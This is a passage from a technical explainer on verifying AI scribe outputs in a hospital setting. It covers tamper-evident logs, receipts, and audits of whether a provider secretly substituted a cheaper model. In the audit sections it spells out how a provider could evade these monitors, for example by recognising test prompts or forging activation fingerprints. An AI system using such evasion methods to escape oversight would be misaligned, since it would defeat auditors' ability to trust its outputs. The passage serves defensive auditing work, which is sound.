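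Outside organisations called witnesses make the comparison routine. Each witness stores the last root it saw. When the vendor presents a new one, the witness asks for a consistency proof and signs the root only if the proof succeeds. The hospital and the lawyer then accept only roots with enough signatures. Suppose there are three witnesses and each root needs two signatures. Two conflicting roots would need four signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness would refuse to do. Witnesses see only hashes, so a university or even a rival hospital could serve as a witness without learning anything about patients.

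Anchoring means publishing the current root where the vendor cannot later change it. If everyone reads the root from the same place, the vendor cannot give different people different roots.

### Certificate Transparency as a precedent

Certificate Transparency, first specified in 2013, applies these methods on the web. A browser uses a certificate to confirm that it has reached a bank's real website, and companies called certification authorities issue these certificates. If an authority mistakenly gives a criminal a certificate for the bank's address, the bank might never find out.

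Under the scheme, authorities submit their certificates to public logs built as Merkle trees. The log's operator returns a signed timestamp, promising to add the certificate within a fixed time. Browsers can reject certificates that lack these timestamps, so authorities and website owners have a strong reason to log them. The bank, or a monitoring service it hires, checks every new entry for certificates the bank never requested.

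If the certificate isn't in the log after the deadline, whoever holds the signed timestamp can use it to prove that the operator broke its promise. But the operator may use the whole period to add the certificate, and may then show readers a root that is itself as old as that period. Laurie and colleagues therefore estimate that a bad certificate can stay hidden from auditors for at most twice the promised delay. If the vendor had 24 hours to add an entry, the hospital might have to wait 48 hours before it could call the entry missing.

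The comparison with a hospital is imperfect because certificates are public and website owners want to read the logs. Visit records cannot be public, and nobody reads them unless it is their job. The hospital could have its own server fetch the new records every night, rebuild the tree, and compare its root with the vendor's signed root. The server would download 41 megabytes a day and see no clinical text.

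The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, has since extended the approach beyond certificates as SCITT (supply chain integrity, transparency and trust). *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes the general design. Someone signs a statement, for example that a piece of software has passed a test. A transparency service checks the signature, applies its admission rules, adds the statement to an append-only record, and returns a receipt. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) defines the receipt's format.

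A SCITT receipt is stronger than a timestamp from Certificate Transparency because the service must register the statement before it issues the receipt. The receipt contains a signed inclusion proof, which anyone who trusts the service's key can check offline. Birkholz and colleagues limit their document to software supply chains but say that the design works for other kinds of supply chain. The hospital's vendor could use it first for approvals and new prompt versions, which are few and seldom contain patient data. For sensitive material, the vendor can sign and register a hash instead of the text.

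### Where to anchor the roots

There are four common places to anchor a root, and they differ mainly in whom the checker has to trust.

| Place | Whom the checker must trust | When it suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | Whoever runs the storage | A company auditing its own staff |
| Timestamping authority | The authority's signing key and clock | Parties that chose the authority in advance |
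| Transparency log | The log's operator, or enough of its witnesses | Parties that chose the log in advance, especially many customers of one vendor |
| Public blockchain | No single company, but the network must keep running and keep its history | Parties that never agreed on an intermediary |

Write-once storage prevents files from being overwritten or deleted before a set date. It stops a rogue employee from tampering with records, but the company that runs it could replace the whole system, so it is weak evidence that the company hasn't tampered with them itself.

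A timestamping authority signs a root together with the time, which proves that the root existed by then. The authority would also sign a second, conflicting root, so the hospital should insist on receiving every timestamp as the authority issues it. A transparency log exposes conflicts better because anyone with access can see all the roots that the vendor has registered.

According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, a public blockchain is the only one of the four options that needs no prior agreement on whom to trust. The anchored root also survives if the vendor goes bankrupt. The checker still has to know which account's anchors count, or the vendor could anchor a second history under another name. In their scheme, each recorder therefore announces its account in advance. If that account anchors two roots for the same batch, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct.

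Anchoring preserves only the root, not the encrypted texts, so the hospital needs its own copy of them or a contract that requires the vendor to keep one.

A blockchain adds little between the hospital and the vendor, since their contract can name a transparency log or a timestamping authority. The patient had no part in that contract and may end up in a dispute with both of them, so she needs an anchor that neither controls. A transparency log with independent witnesses would serve her about as well as a blockchain if she trusts the witnesses.

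The vendor can still rewrite anything it has written since the last anchor, so how often it anchors also matters. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate the cost for different batch sizes. "Main chain" here means Ethereum itself, and "secondary network" means a cheaper network built on top of it.

| Events per anchor | Time left open at one event a second | Cost per 100,000 events, secondary network | Same, main chain |
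|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 | $68,850 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 | $6,885 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $0.23 | $689 |

At 100 events per anchor, the hospital would pay about $670 a year on the secondary network and about $2 million on the main chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues projected these figures by measuring the computing work in 100 transactions on a test network and multiplying it by assumed prices, which fluctuate. A vendor could delay its anchors on purpose, so someone has to check that they arrive on schedule.

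### Measured speed and detection

These methods add very little delay. Bindschaedler and colleagues ran a program that imitates an agent's tool calls, with 10,000 events in each of 30 runs. The full recorder took a median of 48 microseconds per event. They describe this as the added time, but plain logging took 20 microseconds on the same workload, so the increase was about 28. The slowest 1% of events took 30 milliseconds or more, because every hundredth event closes a batch and signs an anchor. In a replay of 38 real events from a coding agent, the increase was about 14 microseconds. Nakrani measured 22 microseconds per event for a hash chain alone. At 80,000 events a day, the full recorder would need roughly half a minute of computing daily, mostly to close batches and sign anchors.

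To test detection, Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a 10,000-event log at ten positions, including the last two. They added the layers of protection one at a time.

| Type of tampering | Hash chain only | With Merkle trees | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork (two histories) | 0% | 0% | 100% |

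The hash chain did not detect changes to the final event or its deletion, because no later event recorded its hash. Checking a single log could not reveal a fork, because each branch was valid on its own. Anchoring revealed the fork because the forked branch's roots differed from the anchored ones.

To escape detection, an altered entry would need the same hash as the original, and nobody has found two texts with the same SHA-256 hash. A test can therefore show only whether the programmers implemented the design correctly. Ten attempts would be weak evidence if detection were a matter of luck, because a method that catches only 75% of changes would catch all ten about one time in 18.

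Nakrani's program edited, deleted, inserted or swapped entries in 2,000 random trials, 500 of each kind, and the hash-chain check detected every change. However, the program did not recompute the hashes that followed. Nakrani acknowledges that a forger who rebuilt the rest of the chain would have escaped detection every time, because the library had no outside anchor. He explains that the check detects a deletion because the next entry no longer fits, but this does not cover deleting the last entry, which has no next one.

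A detection rate of 100% also does not show whether the entries were true when they were recorded. If the vendor's software attaches a draft to the wrong patient, the trail preserves the mistake. Nakrani states that his design assumes honest recording.

This matters most when someone takes over the machine that writes the entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues, following a 1999 paper by Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey, distinguish entries written before the break-in from those written after it. Suppose an intruder gains full control of the vendor's server at 15:00 and the last anchor was at 14:58. The trail still protects the entries up to 14:58, but the intruder can rewrite those from the next two minutes and make up every entry after 15:00 with valid hashes and signatures. More frequent anchoring shortens the two-minute gap but doesn't prevent false entries after the break-in.

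Like an intruder who has taken control of the log, a vendor that intends to deceive its customers can write false entries from the first day and never need to alter them. Anchoring still helps, because the vendor has to commit to its entries before it knows which notes will lead to complaints.

### Events that never entered the trail

Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their recorder's goals. If an action bypasses the recording software, the hashes and the links between them stay intact, so they don't reveal the omission. The chain of batches exposes a missing batch but not an event left out of a batch.

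Sequence numbers are the simplest partial remedy. If the trail contains entries 4416 and 4418, someone has removed 4417. But the vendor's software assigns the numbers as it writes, so skipping an event leaves no gap. Numbers are more useful if someone else issues them. For example, the hospital's appointment system could issue one for each visit before the recording starts, and the vendor would then have to account for each number. Recording each request before sending it to the model also helps. If the vendor dislikes the answer and leaves it out, the trail still contains an unexplained request with no answer.

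A gateway makes it harder to skip recording. The vendor sends all traffic through one program that records each message before passing it on. Only that program has the passwords for the model company's API and the hospital's chart system, so the drafting software cannot reach either one directly. But the vendor still runs the gateway and could install a second one. The hospital can run the gateway to its own charts, which would capture every filed note but none of the drafts that the vendor discarded. For the vendor's gateway, Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest trusted hardware that proves which recording program is running, though they have not built it.

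A second party's records can expose what the vendor left out. Suppose the hospital sent 10,000 recordings yesterday, the vendor's trail shows 10,000 drafts, and the model company billed the vendor for 10,400 requests. The extra 400 may be harmless retries after a timeout, but they should appear in the trail. Bills are useful because the model company wants to be paid for every request and the vendor has reason to dispute any it did not make. Matching individual request numbers is best, because equal totals can conceal one missing event and one invented one. The method fails if both companies leave out the same event.

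### Receipts

Receipts let the people who use the outputs check for omissions themselves. The vendor sends a signed receipt with each draft, promising that the trail contains the draft's hash or will contain it by a stated time. After that time, the hospital asks for an inclusion proof. If the vendor cannot provide one that leads to the anchored root, the hospital has signed evidence that the vendor broke its promise. This evidence does not establish intent, because a software crash could also cause the failure.

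A vendor could avoid making the promise by sending no receipt. Certificate Transparency addresses this by letting browsers refuse certificates that lack timestamps, and Birkholz and colleagues advise against accepting statements without a receipt from a trusted service. The hospital's chart system should likewise refuse to file any draft without a valid receipt.

A fairly small number of checks can reveal a common omission. Suppose the vendor issues receipts for all its drafts but leaves 1% of them out of the trail. A receipt chosen at random has a 99% chance of belonging to a logged draft. The chance that 300 independently chosen receipts all do so is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the checks reveal the problem with a probability of 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. Rarer omissions need many more checks:

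| Share of drafts not logged | Chance that 300 checks reveal it | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (100 a day) | 95% | About 300 |
| 0.1% (10 a day) | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% (1 a day) | 3% | About 30,000 |

The calculation assumes that the vendor cannot predict which receipts someone will check. If all 300 receipts come from one clinic, they may show only that logging works in that clinic. Patients who request proofs are also not a random sample, because people who suspect an error are more likely to ask.

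The hospital doesn't need to sample, because it receives every receipt. The proofs for 10,000 drafts a day would take up about 5 megabytes, and software could check them all overnight. Laurie and colleagues point out that anyone who requests a proof for one entry reveals an interest in it. If the lawyer asks the vendor about the penicillin note, the vendor learns that a dispute may be coming. Checking every entry avoids this problem. Sampling is more useful when thousands of users each hold only a few receipts.

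Receipts cover only what reaches a user. If the assistant drafted the note twice and the vendor discarded the first draft, nobody outside the vendor has a receipt for it. The model company's request records may be the only independent evidence that it existed.

### A claim of provable completeness

Some proposals have goals that these methods cannot meet. In *Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)*, Kamimura (2026) aims for "provably complete" audit trails for AI systems. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone may submit to the IETF. It is one person's proposal, is not a standard, and expires on 22 January 2027.

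Kamimura argues that auditors can detect an operator who selectively omits unfavourable records, mainly by using inclusion proofs, consistency proofs and sequence numbers together. But these checks can miss an output that was never recorded. If a vendor's system produces ten drafts and the vendor records only nine, numbered 1 to 9, all three checks pass. The inclusion proofs succeed because all nine are in the tree, the consistency proofs succeed because nobody removed anything, and the numbers have no gaps.

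A missing version 7 UUID leaves no visible gap, although the draft also suggests that these identifiers can help reveal gaps. They combine the time with random digits, so they do not run consecutively.

A narrower version of the claim is sound. The methods can show that no one has removed an entry since the vendor published a root covering it, and that an auditor has received every entry under that root. Ordinary logs offer neither assurance. But the methods can't show that everything that happened was recorded, which is what a patient harmed by an unrecorded draft needs. Birkholz and colleagues are more cautious about the SCITT architecture, on which Kamimura builds, and warn that issuers can withhold statements or submit only some of them.

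If a vendor advertises a complete trail, the hospital should ask which independent list the vendor has checked it against. The appointment list can be used to check that every visit has a draft, and the model company's request records can be used to check that every request has an entry. If the vendor can't name such a list, its claim covers only the entries it chose to write.

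## Checking which model ran by re-running it or testing its outputs

The sample entry for the filed note lists the model as "M-4.2 (as reported by model company)". Hashes and anchors protect that name from later changes, but the model company's server can put any name in a response, regardless of which model wrote the text.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that large models are expensive to run, which gives a provider a reason to substitute a smaller or more heavily quantized one. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but only 35 at 4 bits. A quantized model often gives answers similar to the original's.

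A provider may also substitute a model without meaning to cheat, for example by sending requests to another version when the advertised one is overloaded. Ordinary faults can have a similar effect. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a bug at the AI company Anthropic that went undetected for weeks. It kept the software from choosing the most likely words, and some English prompts got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters.

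### What audits of commercial services have found

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tested 31 endpoints, which are addresses where a provider offers a particular model, in summer 2024. Nine companies ran them, all serving versions of Meta's Llama, whose weights anyone can download. The output of 11 endpoints differed from that of Meta's published weights. The false alarm rate was at most 1% per endpoint, so fewer than one false alarm would be expected across all 31. The cause could be quantization, a hidden watermark or a bug, and the test cannot distinguish between them. Some endpoints' output differed from the genuine model's as much as an unrelated model's would have. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, whose endpoints all passed. The models are now obsolete, so the audit is better evidence that endpoints can differ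 from the published model than of which companies' endpoints do so today.

In *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues examined 24 endpoints from three unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, using a fingerprinting tool that asks set questions and matches the answers to known models. At 11 endpoints (45.8%), the best match was not the advertised model. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 resembled GLM-4-9B, a small model that anyone can download. But four of the 11 matched a newer or larger model than the one advertised, which a dishonest reseller would have little reason to supply. Some mismatches may therefore come from careless configuration or errors by the tool. Zhang and colleagues say that a fingerprint does not prove which model ran or what the reseller intended.

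One of their results should worry a hospital more than the mismatches. Google's own Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of a set of medical licensing questions correctly, while each reseller's version answered about 37% correctly. The tool identified all three as Gemini 2.5 Flash, so either it missed a substitution or the right model ran with badly wrong settings.

Differences between providers seem to be normal even when they serve the same open model. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) compared providers of one such model through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to providers, and could tell 14 of 15 pairs apart. A difference between two providers does not show which one is serving the model faithfully, or whether either is.

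None of these audits tested whether a company had substituted another model for its own closed one, which is the case the hospital faces. How often companies do this is unknown.

### Statistical tests from outside

The simplest test is to prompt the model for its identity, but this works badly. Cai and colleagues found that the outputs usually identified only the model's family and developer, and that a hidden instruction such as "You are LLaMA" often produced a false name.

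A two-sample test compares the API's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. The version by Gao and colleagues works as follows:

1. Choose about 25 prompts and send each one to the API roughly ten times.
2. Collect the same number of answers from the trusted copy, with the same settings.
3. Compare answers to the same prompt two at a time, counting the positions at which they have the same character.
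4. Average these counts within each set and between the sets, and compute the distance D.
5. Shuffle all the answers into two random sets and compute D again. Repeat this 1,000 times. If the real D is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the two sources differ.

```
D = (average within API) + (average within copy) − 2 × (average between)

same model:       12 + 12 − 2×12 = 0
different model:  12 + 12 − 2×9  = 6
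```

The test needs repeated answers because a language model's output is normally partly random. With 250 answers from each side, it detected alterations such as quantization about three times in four (median power 77.4%). Each audit of a commercial endpoint cost less than a dollar.

The vendor has no trusted copy of a closed model to test against, but it can save a few hundred of the model's answers on the day the hospital approves the assistant and compare later answers with them. This shows whether the model has changed since approval, but not whether it was the advertised model to begin with.

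A provider can weaken the test by using a substitute model for only some responses. When Cai and colleagues took 20% of the answers from an 8-bit version and the rest from the genuine model, the test detected the mixture no more often than it raised false alarms. If one answer in 20 comes from the substitute, the average moves one-twentieth as far as it would with full substitution. Random variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so the tester needs about 400 times as many answers to detect the smaller shift.

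A test does better if it looks for individual answers that the genuine model would almost never give. IRIS, the method that Zhang and colleagues used to compare providers, asks for random digits or short random strings, because models differ in which ones they tend to produce. If the substitute often gives such answers, the number of queries needed grows only in inverse proportion to its share of the traffic. In a diagnostic on typical pairs of distinct commercial models, it took about 8 queries to detect a 40% share and 64 to detect 5%. The full audit, which fixes the false alarm rate, used 80 queries and caught a 30% share 85% of the time. That average leaves out 54 of the 272 pairs, in which the advertised model had no distinctive tendencies or the two models were closely related, and a quantized copy is about as closely related to the advertised model as a substitute can be.

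The provider may also recognise the test. If it sees a known benchmark question or the same prompt ten times in a row, it can send those requests to the genuine model and all others to the cheap one. Requests for random digits would also stand out among consultation transcripts.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using ordinary requests and sending each prompt only once. For every prompt, the tester generates many answers with a local copy of the model, scores them and the API's answer by how predictable their words are under the local copy, and notes where the API's answer ranks. If the models are the same, that answer is equally likely to have any rank, so the ranks spread out evenly over many prompts. A cluster at one end indicates a different model. The method is harder to evade, but according to Karvonen and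 colleagues it does not reliably detect 8-bit quantization.

These tests also make mistakes when nobody is evading them. In the reseller study's controlled trial with known substitutions, the two-sample test missed 18.7% of the substitutions and wrongly flagged 4.7% of the endpoints that had none. Even a correct result describes an endpoint over some period, so it cannot show which model drafted the note with the missing penicillin allergy.

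### Why the same model can give different answers

An auditor can check a particular note by running the same model on the same input and comparing the results. The results usually don't match exactly, even when the software always picks the most likely word. Cai and colleagues tried this with 100 prompts on two open models, and the answers from commercial services never exactly matched their own.

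The reason is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. With only three significant digits:

```
(1000 + 4) + 4  →  1000 + 4  →  1000
1000 + (4 + 4)  →  1000 + 8  →  1010
```

A model performs billions of such additions for each token (a word or piece of a word). Their order depends on the processor type, the software, and how many customers' requests the server is processing in the same batch. If two candidate tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can decide which one is picked, and that changes the rest of the text. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt on one model produced 80 different answers, even though the software always picked the highest-scoring token.

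Programmers can remove this variation by fixing the order of the additions regardless of batch size. The model then gives identical results as long as the software and processor stay the same, so the auditor can demand an exact match. This slows the server, which can no longer use the fastest method for its current load. It also doesn't help an auditor whose processors differ from the provider's.

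The alternative is to tolerate small differences, which is feasible because rounding noise is much smaller than the effect of changing the model. In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) compared logits, the raw scores that a model gives to every possible next token. Repeated runs of the same model differed by at most 10.9 on their measure of distance. Quantizing the model to 8 bits changed the scores by at least 3,499, and a single step of further training changed them by at least 471. The models tested were small. A customer who receives only text also cannot measure these scores directly, so the auditor has to work from whatever the provider supplies.

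### TOPLOC and activation fingerprints

The provider can supply a little evidence from inside the model. As a model processes a token, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers called activations. TOPLOC, which Ong and colleagues proposed in 2025, turns some of them into a fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues describe its steps:

1. While generating the answer, the provider records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the model's last hidden layer.
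2. It encodes them compactly and sends them with the answer.
3. The checker feeds the prompt and the finished answer into a trusted copy of the model. Reading a finished text is faster than writing one, because the model can process many tokens at once.
4. The checker compares its own activations with the fingerprint and accepts the answer if the differences stay below a threshold.

TOPLOC uses one threshold for all models, which Karvonen and colleagues say is too coarse to catch quantization. Their alternative, Activation-DiFR, compresses all the activations for a token into a few numbers. The provider and checker start from the same random seed, so they generate the same table of multipliers. Each multiplies its activations by this table, and the checker measures the distance between the two results. Activation-DiFR needed less data than TOPLOC to reach the same accuracy.

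Both methods show that the right model processed the text, but not that it chose the words. A provider could let a cheap model draft the note, have the advertised model read the draft once, and send a perfect fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues reply that the provider would still have to pay to run the advertised model. By their own estimate, though, a model can process a finished text three to five times as fast as it can write one, so the provider could still save some money, though less than by not running the advertised model at all.

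### Token-DiFR

Token-DiFR closes this gap by checking the choice of tokens. To pick each token, the model gives every candidate a logit, the software adds a random number to each logit, and the candidate with the highest total wins. Anyone who knows the seed can reproduce the random numbers, so the logits then determine which token should be chosen.

1. The vendor sends a seed with its request, and the model company generates the draft in the usual way.
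2. The checker feeds the prompt and the finished draft into a trusted copy of the model and obtains the logits at every position.
3. The checker recreates the random numbers from the seed and adds them to the logits. The highest total shows which token the checker would have chosen.
4. The checker subtracts the total of the token in the draft from that highest total. The result is the margin, which is zero if the tokens agree.
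5. The checker caps very large margins, averages them over many tokens, and compares the average with those from honest runs.

Suppose the draft has reached the words "allergic to":

```
candidate      logit   random   total
penicillin      8.1     0.4      8.5    checker's choice
amoxicillin     7.6     0.8      8.4
latex           5.0     1.1      6.1

draft says penicillin:    8.5 − 8.5 = 0
draft says amoxicillin:   8.5 − 8.4 = 0.1
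draft says latex:         8.5 − 6.1 = 2.4
```

Rounding could explain a margin of 0.1, since the two totals are nearly tied, but it is unlikely to explain one of 2.4. (The example sets the temperature, which scales the random numbers, to 1.) In experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, more than 98% of an honest provider's tokens exactly matched the checker's. With slightly wrong settings, often more than 95% still matched, so a checker has to compare many tokens to detect the difference.

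In their main result, Token-DiFR detects 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 output tokens, and Activation-DiFR does so with 2. AUC, the area under the curve, measures how well a score separates two groups. If one batch of tokens is picked at random from the genuine model and one from the quantized model, the AUC is the probability that the quantized batch has the higher average margin, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At 0.999, the order would be wrong for one pair in 1,000. The published figures use a stricter variant, which considers only thresholds at which honest providers are falsely flagged at most 1% of the time.

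A single visit note may not be enough, even though many are longer than 300 tokens (roughly 225 words). The experiments drew tokens at random from many answers, and neighbouring tokens in one note may carry less information. Subtler changes also take more text to detect. Detecting compression of the model's working memory, rather than its weights, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The basic method could not reliably detect a small change of temperature in the largest of the three models tested, which has 30 billion weights, when the honest runs came from a mixture of processors. Karvonen and colleagues expect reliable results from batches of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, but point out that this verifies the batch as a whole, not each answer in it. They have not tested speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation by having a small model propose tokens for the large one to check.

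### What the checker needs

Re-execution requires the model's weights, everything the model received, and, for Token-DiFR, the seed. The trail therefore has to add the seed, the temperature and other sampling settings, the numerical precision, and the version of the software that ran the model to what the sample entry records. The vendor must also keep the full prompt and transcript, not only their hashes. Someone has to keep the old weights too, because if the model company deletes version 4.2 a year after the visit, nobody can re-run the model to check the note.

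Anyone can meet these conditions for an open model if the provider accepts a seed. Customers can also do without a seed by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the software always pick the most likely token. But a dishonest provider could serve the genuine model only at that setting. If the provider refuses to share seeds for normal traffic, the checker can measure how unlikely the text's tokens are, on average, under the trusted copy. This test needs about five to ten times as many samples to detect quantization, and Karvonen and colleagues showed that a dishonest provider could defeat it by adjusting the temperature.

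The company behind a closed model will not give its weights to the hospital or the vendor, so the checker has to be an auditor whom the company trusts with its weights and the hospital trusts with its transcripts. The auditor should first compare the weights with the commitment the company published earlier. Otherwise the company could hand over the quantized weights it has been using all along, and every re-run would match.

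Pal and colleagues propose a way to check the model without regenerating the answer. The user hides a few test tokens with known logits in an encrypted prompt, and a provider running a different model returns the wrong logits for them. The check also assumes public weights, and it requires the provider to run the model on encrypted input, which is far slower than normal use. Zero-knowledge proofs and attestation by trusted hardware are other ways to avoid handing over the weights.

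### Spot-checking

Re-running all 10,000 notes a day would be wasteful, and an auditor doesn't need to. Suppose the model company substitutes a cheaper model for 5% of responses, or 500 notes a day, and the auditor re-runs 100 notes chosen at random. If each re-run identifies the model correctly, the calculation is the same as for sampled receipts:

```
chance of catching at least one  =  1 − 0.95^100  =  0.994
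```

The auditor would catch the company 99.4% of the time. In the outside test by Cai and colleagues, substitution went undetected even when the share of substituted responses was four times as large. Re-execution does better because the auditor checks each response separately, so genuine responses don't dilute the evidence from substituted ones.

If each re-run recognised a substituted response only half the time, the chance of catching at least one would fall to 1 − 0.975^100, or 92%. False alarms are a bigger problem. With a false alarm rate of 1% per note, an honest company would have a 63% chance of at least one flag in 100 re-runs. A single flag is therefore a reason to re-run more notes, preferably on the type of processor the provider uses, not grounds for an accusation.

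As with receipts, the company must not know the sample in advance. If the auditor draws it only after the vendor has anchored the day's root, the company cannot produce better drafts for the selected visits. The computing cost is small. 100 notes at 4,000 tokens each come to 400,000 tokens, and Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of generating text at a few dollars per million tokens. The auditor's main expense is access to the weights and to processors large enough to run them.

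A sample of 100 would contain only about five of the day's 500 substituted notes, and probably not the patient's. After a complaint, the auditor should therefore re-run the patient's note. If the note is long enough, the auditor can detect a different model or heavy quantization. With a short note, the auditor may be able to say only that the day's notes as a batch came from the advertised model.

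## Checking which model ran with trusted hardware

To re-run the hospital's notes, an auditor needs the model company's weights and the patients' transcripts, and either side may refuse to hand them over. A trusted execution environment, available on some processors, can avoid this problem. It is a hardware-isolated area designed to stop the machine's owner from reading or altering its contents. The model company can run its model there and send customers an attestation, a signed statement identifying the software that is running. This gives customers evidence about the model without revealing the weights. Cloud companies sell this as confidential computing.

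### Remote attestation step by step

Suppose the vendor wants to know what is running on the model company's server before it sends a transcript. Designs differ between manufacturers, but the exchange goes roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer gives the processor a secret signing key, which nobody is supposed to be able to extract, and certifies the matching public key.
2. When the protected area starts, the hardware hashes the firmware and the software it loads. The result is the measurement.
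3. The software in the protected area creates a fresh pair of encryption keys and keeps the secret one inside.
4. The vendor's program sends a random number.
5. The processor signs the measurement, the public encryption key and the random number.
6. The vendor's program checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, looks for its own random number, and compares the measurement with the expected value that the model company has published.
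7. If everything matches, the program encrypts the transcript with the public key. Only the software in the protected area can decrypt it.

The random number keeps the company from replaying an old attestation, as Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* explains. Signing the encryption key stops the company from attesting one machine and receiving the data on another.

The measurement usually covers only what the machine loads at the start. A model's weights are large and arrive later, so the attested software has to hash them itself and add the result to what the processor signs:

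```
measurement      b3e80f52…   firmware and serving software
weights hash     6fa17c09…   computed by the serving software
encryption key   d4419ae6…
random number    7710c2fb…   chosen by the vendor's program
signature        e95b03d8…   valid under the manufacturer's certificate
```

Without the second line, the vendor would learn which program ran but not which model. If the serving software also uses the secret random number from the company's earlier commitment, the vendor can compare the two fingerprints directly.

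### Why someone has to inspect the software

The measurement is a hash, so it doesn't show what the software does. A serving program could load and hash the advertised weights, then send the transcript to a cheaper model elsewhere instead of using them to write the draft. If the company publishes that program's hash as the expected value, every step above succeeds and the vendor still gets the cheaper model's draft.

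*A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) points out that attestation can confirm that the intended software is running but can't detect a flaw or a backdoor in it. The framework requires that reviewers can inspect the software, that they sign a statement about the version they reviewed, and that users can confirm through attestation that the running copy is that version. An outside audit of Nitro, Amazon's protected-computing system, did not meet the last requirement because nothing technical linked the audited designs to the machines in production.

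If the source code is public, a reproducible build can link it to the expected hash. Anyone who compiles the code gets the same program, byte for byte, and can compare its hash with the expected one. Intel offers this for its TDX modules, the software behind its protected virtual machines. For AMD's equivalent firmware, the framework's survey found published code without even basic documentation.

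A public log of releases helps when few people have time to read code. The company enters the hash of each release in an append-only log, and the customer's software refuses to connect to a machine whose measurement is not in the log. The company then can't prepare a special version for one customer without leaving a public entry. *Attestation in the age of AI*, from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, says that a log does not guarantee that anyone has inspected the software, but that an operator can't deploy a malicious build and then hide it. For the hospital, the log is most useful after a complaint, when an investigator can look up the release that handled the visit, if the company has kept a copy.

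These checks are easy to get wrong. Trail of Bits, a security company, reviewed a service that runs language models in protected virtual machines. The company found that outsiders could not reproduce the machine images and rated this a high-severity problem. It also found that one of the log checks might fail silently, which it rated low severity.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle AI requests that are too complex for a phone or laptop. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the user's device encrypts each request so that only servers whose attested measurements match a release in a public log can read it. The servers have no remote login and no general-purpose logging, and they delete the user's data after sending the answer.

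Apple promised to publish the software for every production release within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if the related device updates came out first. A bad release could therefore run for up to three months before outsiders could examine it, although Apple could not remove the log entry without detection. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let researchers run a slightly modified copy of the server software on a Mac. Apple also pays for reports of serious flaws.

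Apple's Private Cloud Compute ran only on Apple's own chips until June 2026, when *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced its extension to Google's data centers, where it uses NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware used for the service. For components that could leak user data if compromised, attestation depends on keys from at least two independent manufacturers. Apple and Google also wrote open-source software for the host machines so that outsiders can inspect it, as Google's Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) report in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*. Apple said it would phase in the full protections during a summer preview, so the earliest users did not have all of them.

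In August 2026, Apple paid the researcher Drinor Selmanaj $150,000 for finding a flaw in the service. Belfiore (2026), in *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple*, reports that a faulty check during a server's startup let Selmanaj divert data linked to the AI requests the server handled. Attestation does not protect against a bug in an approved release, because the expected hash is that of the buggy software. The bounty gives researchers a reason to look for such bugs and report them.

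Apple built this design for privacy, so the servers keep nothing that an investigator could read after a complaint. A hospital adapting it would need attested software that returns a signed receipt with each draft, and it would have to store the receipts itself.

### Similar services from Meta and Google

Meta uses the same approach for AI features in WhatsApp. Before a phone sends any messages, it compares the server's measurements with a third-party ledger, according to Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025). Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, keeps the ledger. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), a security review of the message summaries, says that Cloudflare's logs contain hashes of the prompts as well as the software images. A hospital whose scribe vendor had its prompts logged this way would notice a change of prompt on the day it happened.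 PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* says outsiders can audit the logged programs, but the models stay private.

When Google launched its Private AI Compute service in 2025, it relied more on an outside auditor, which validated the design. Google left deeper independent verification to later releases.

### Attestable Audits

Any of these services can show a user which software answered, but not how well its model performs. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues use protected areas to tie a test result to the model that later serves users. They assume that the model company won't share its weights and that the auditor will show its test only to a regulator.

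1. The auditor and the regulator agree on a test program and test data.
2. A new protected area starts and publishes an attestation with its encryption key. The company and the auditor each check it.
3. The company sends its encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted test. Neither can read what the other sent.
4. The software in the protected area decrypts both and runs the test in a sandbox, a confined space that keeps the model and the test program from interfering with anything else.
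5. It releases a single overall score, with an attestation that links the score to the hashes of the model and the test. Both go into a public log, and the protected area shuts down.
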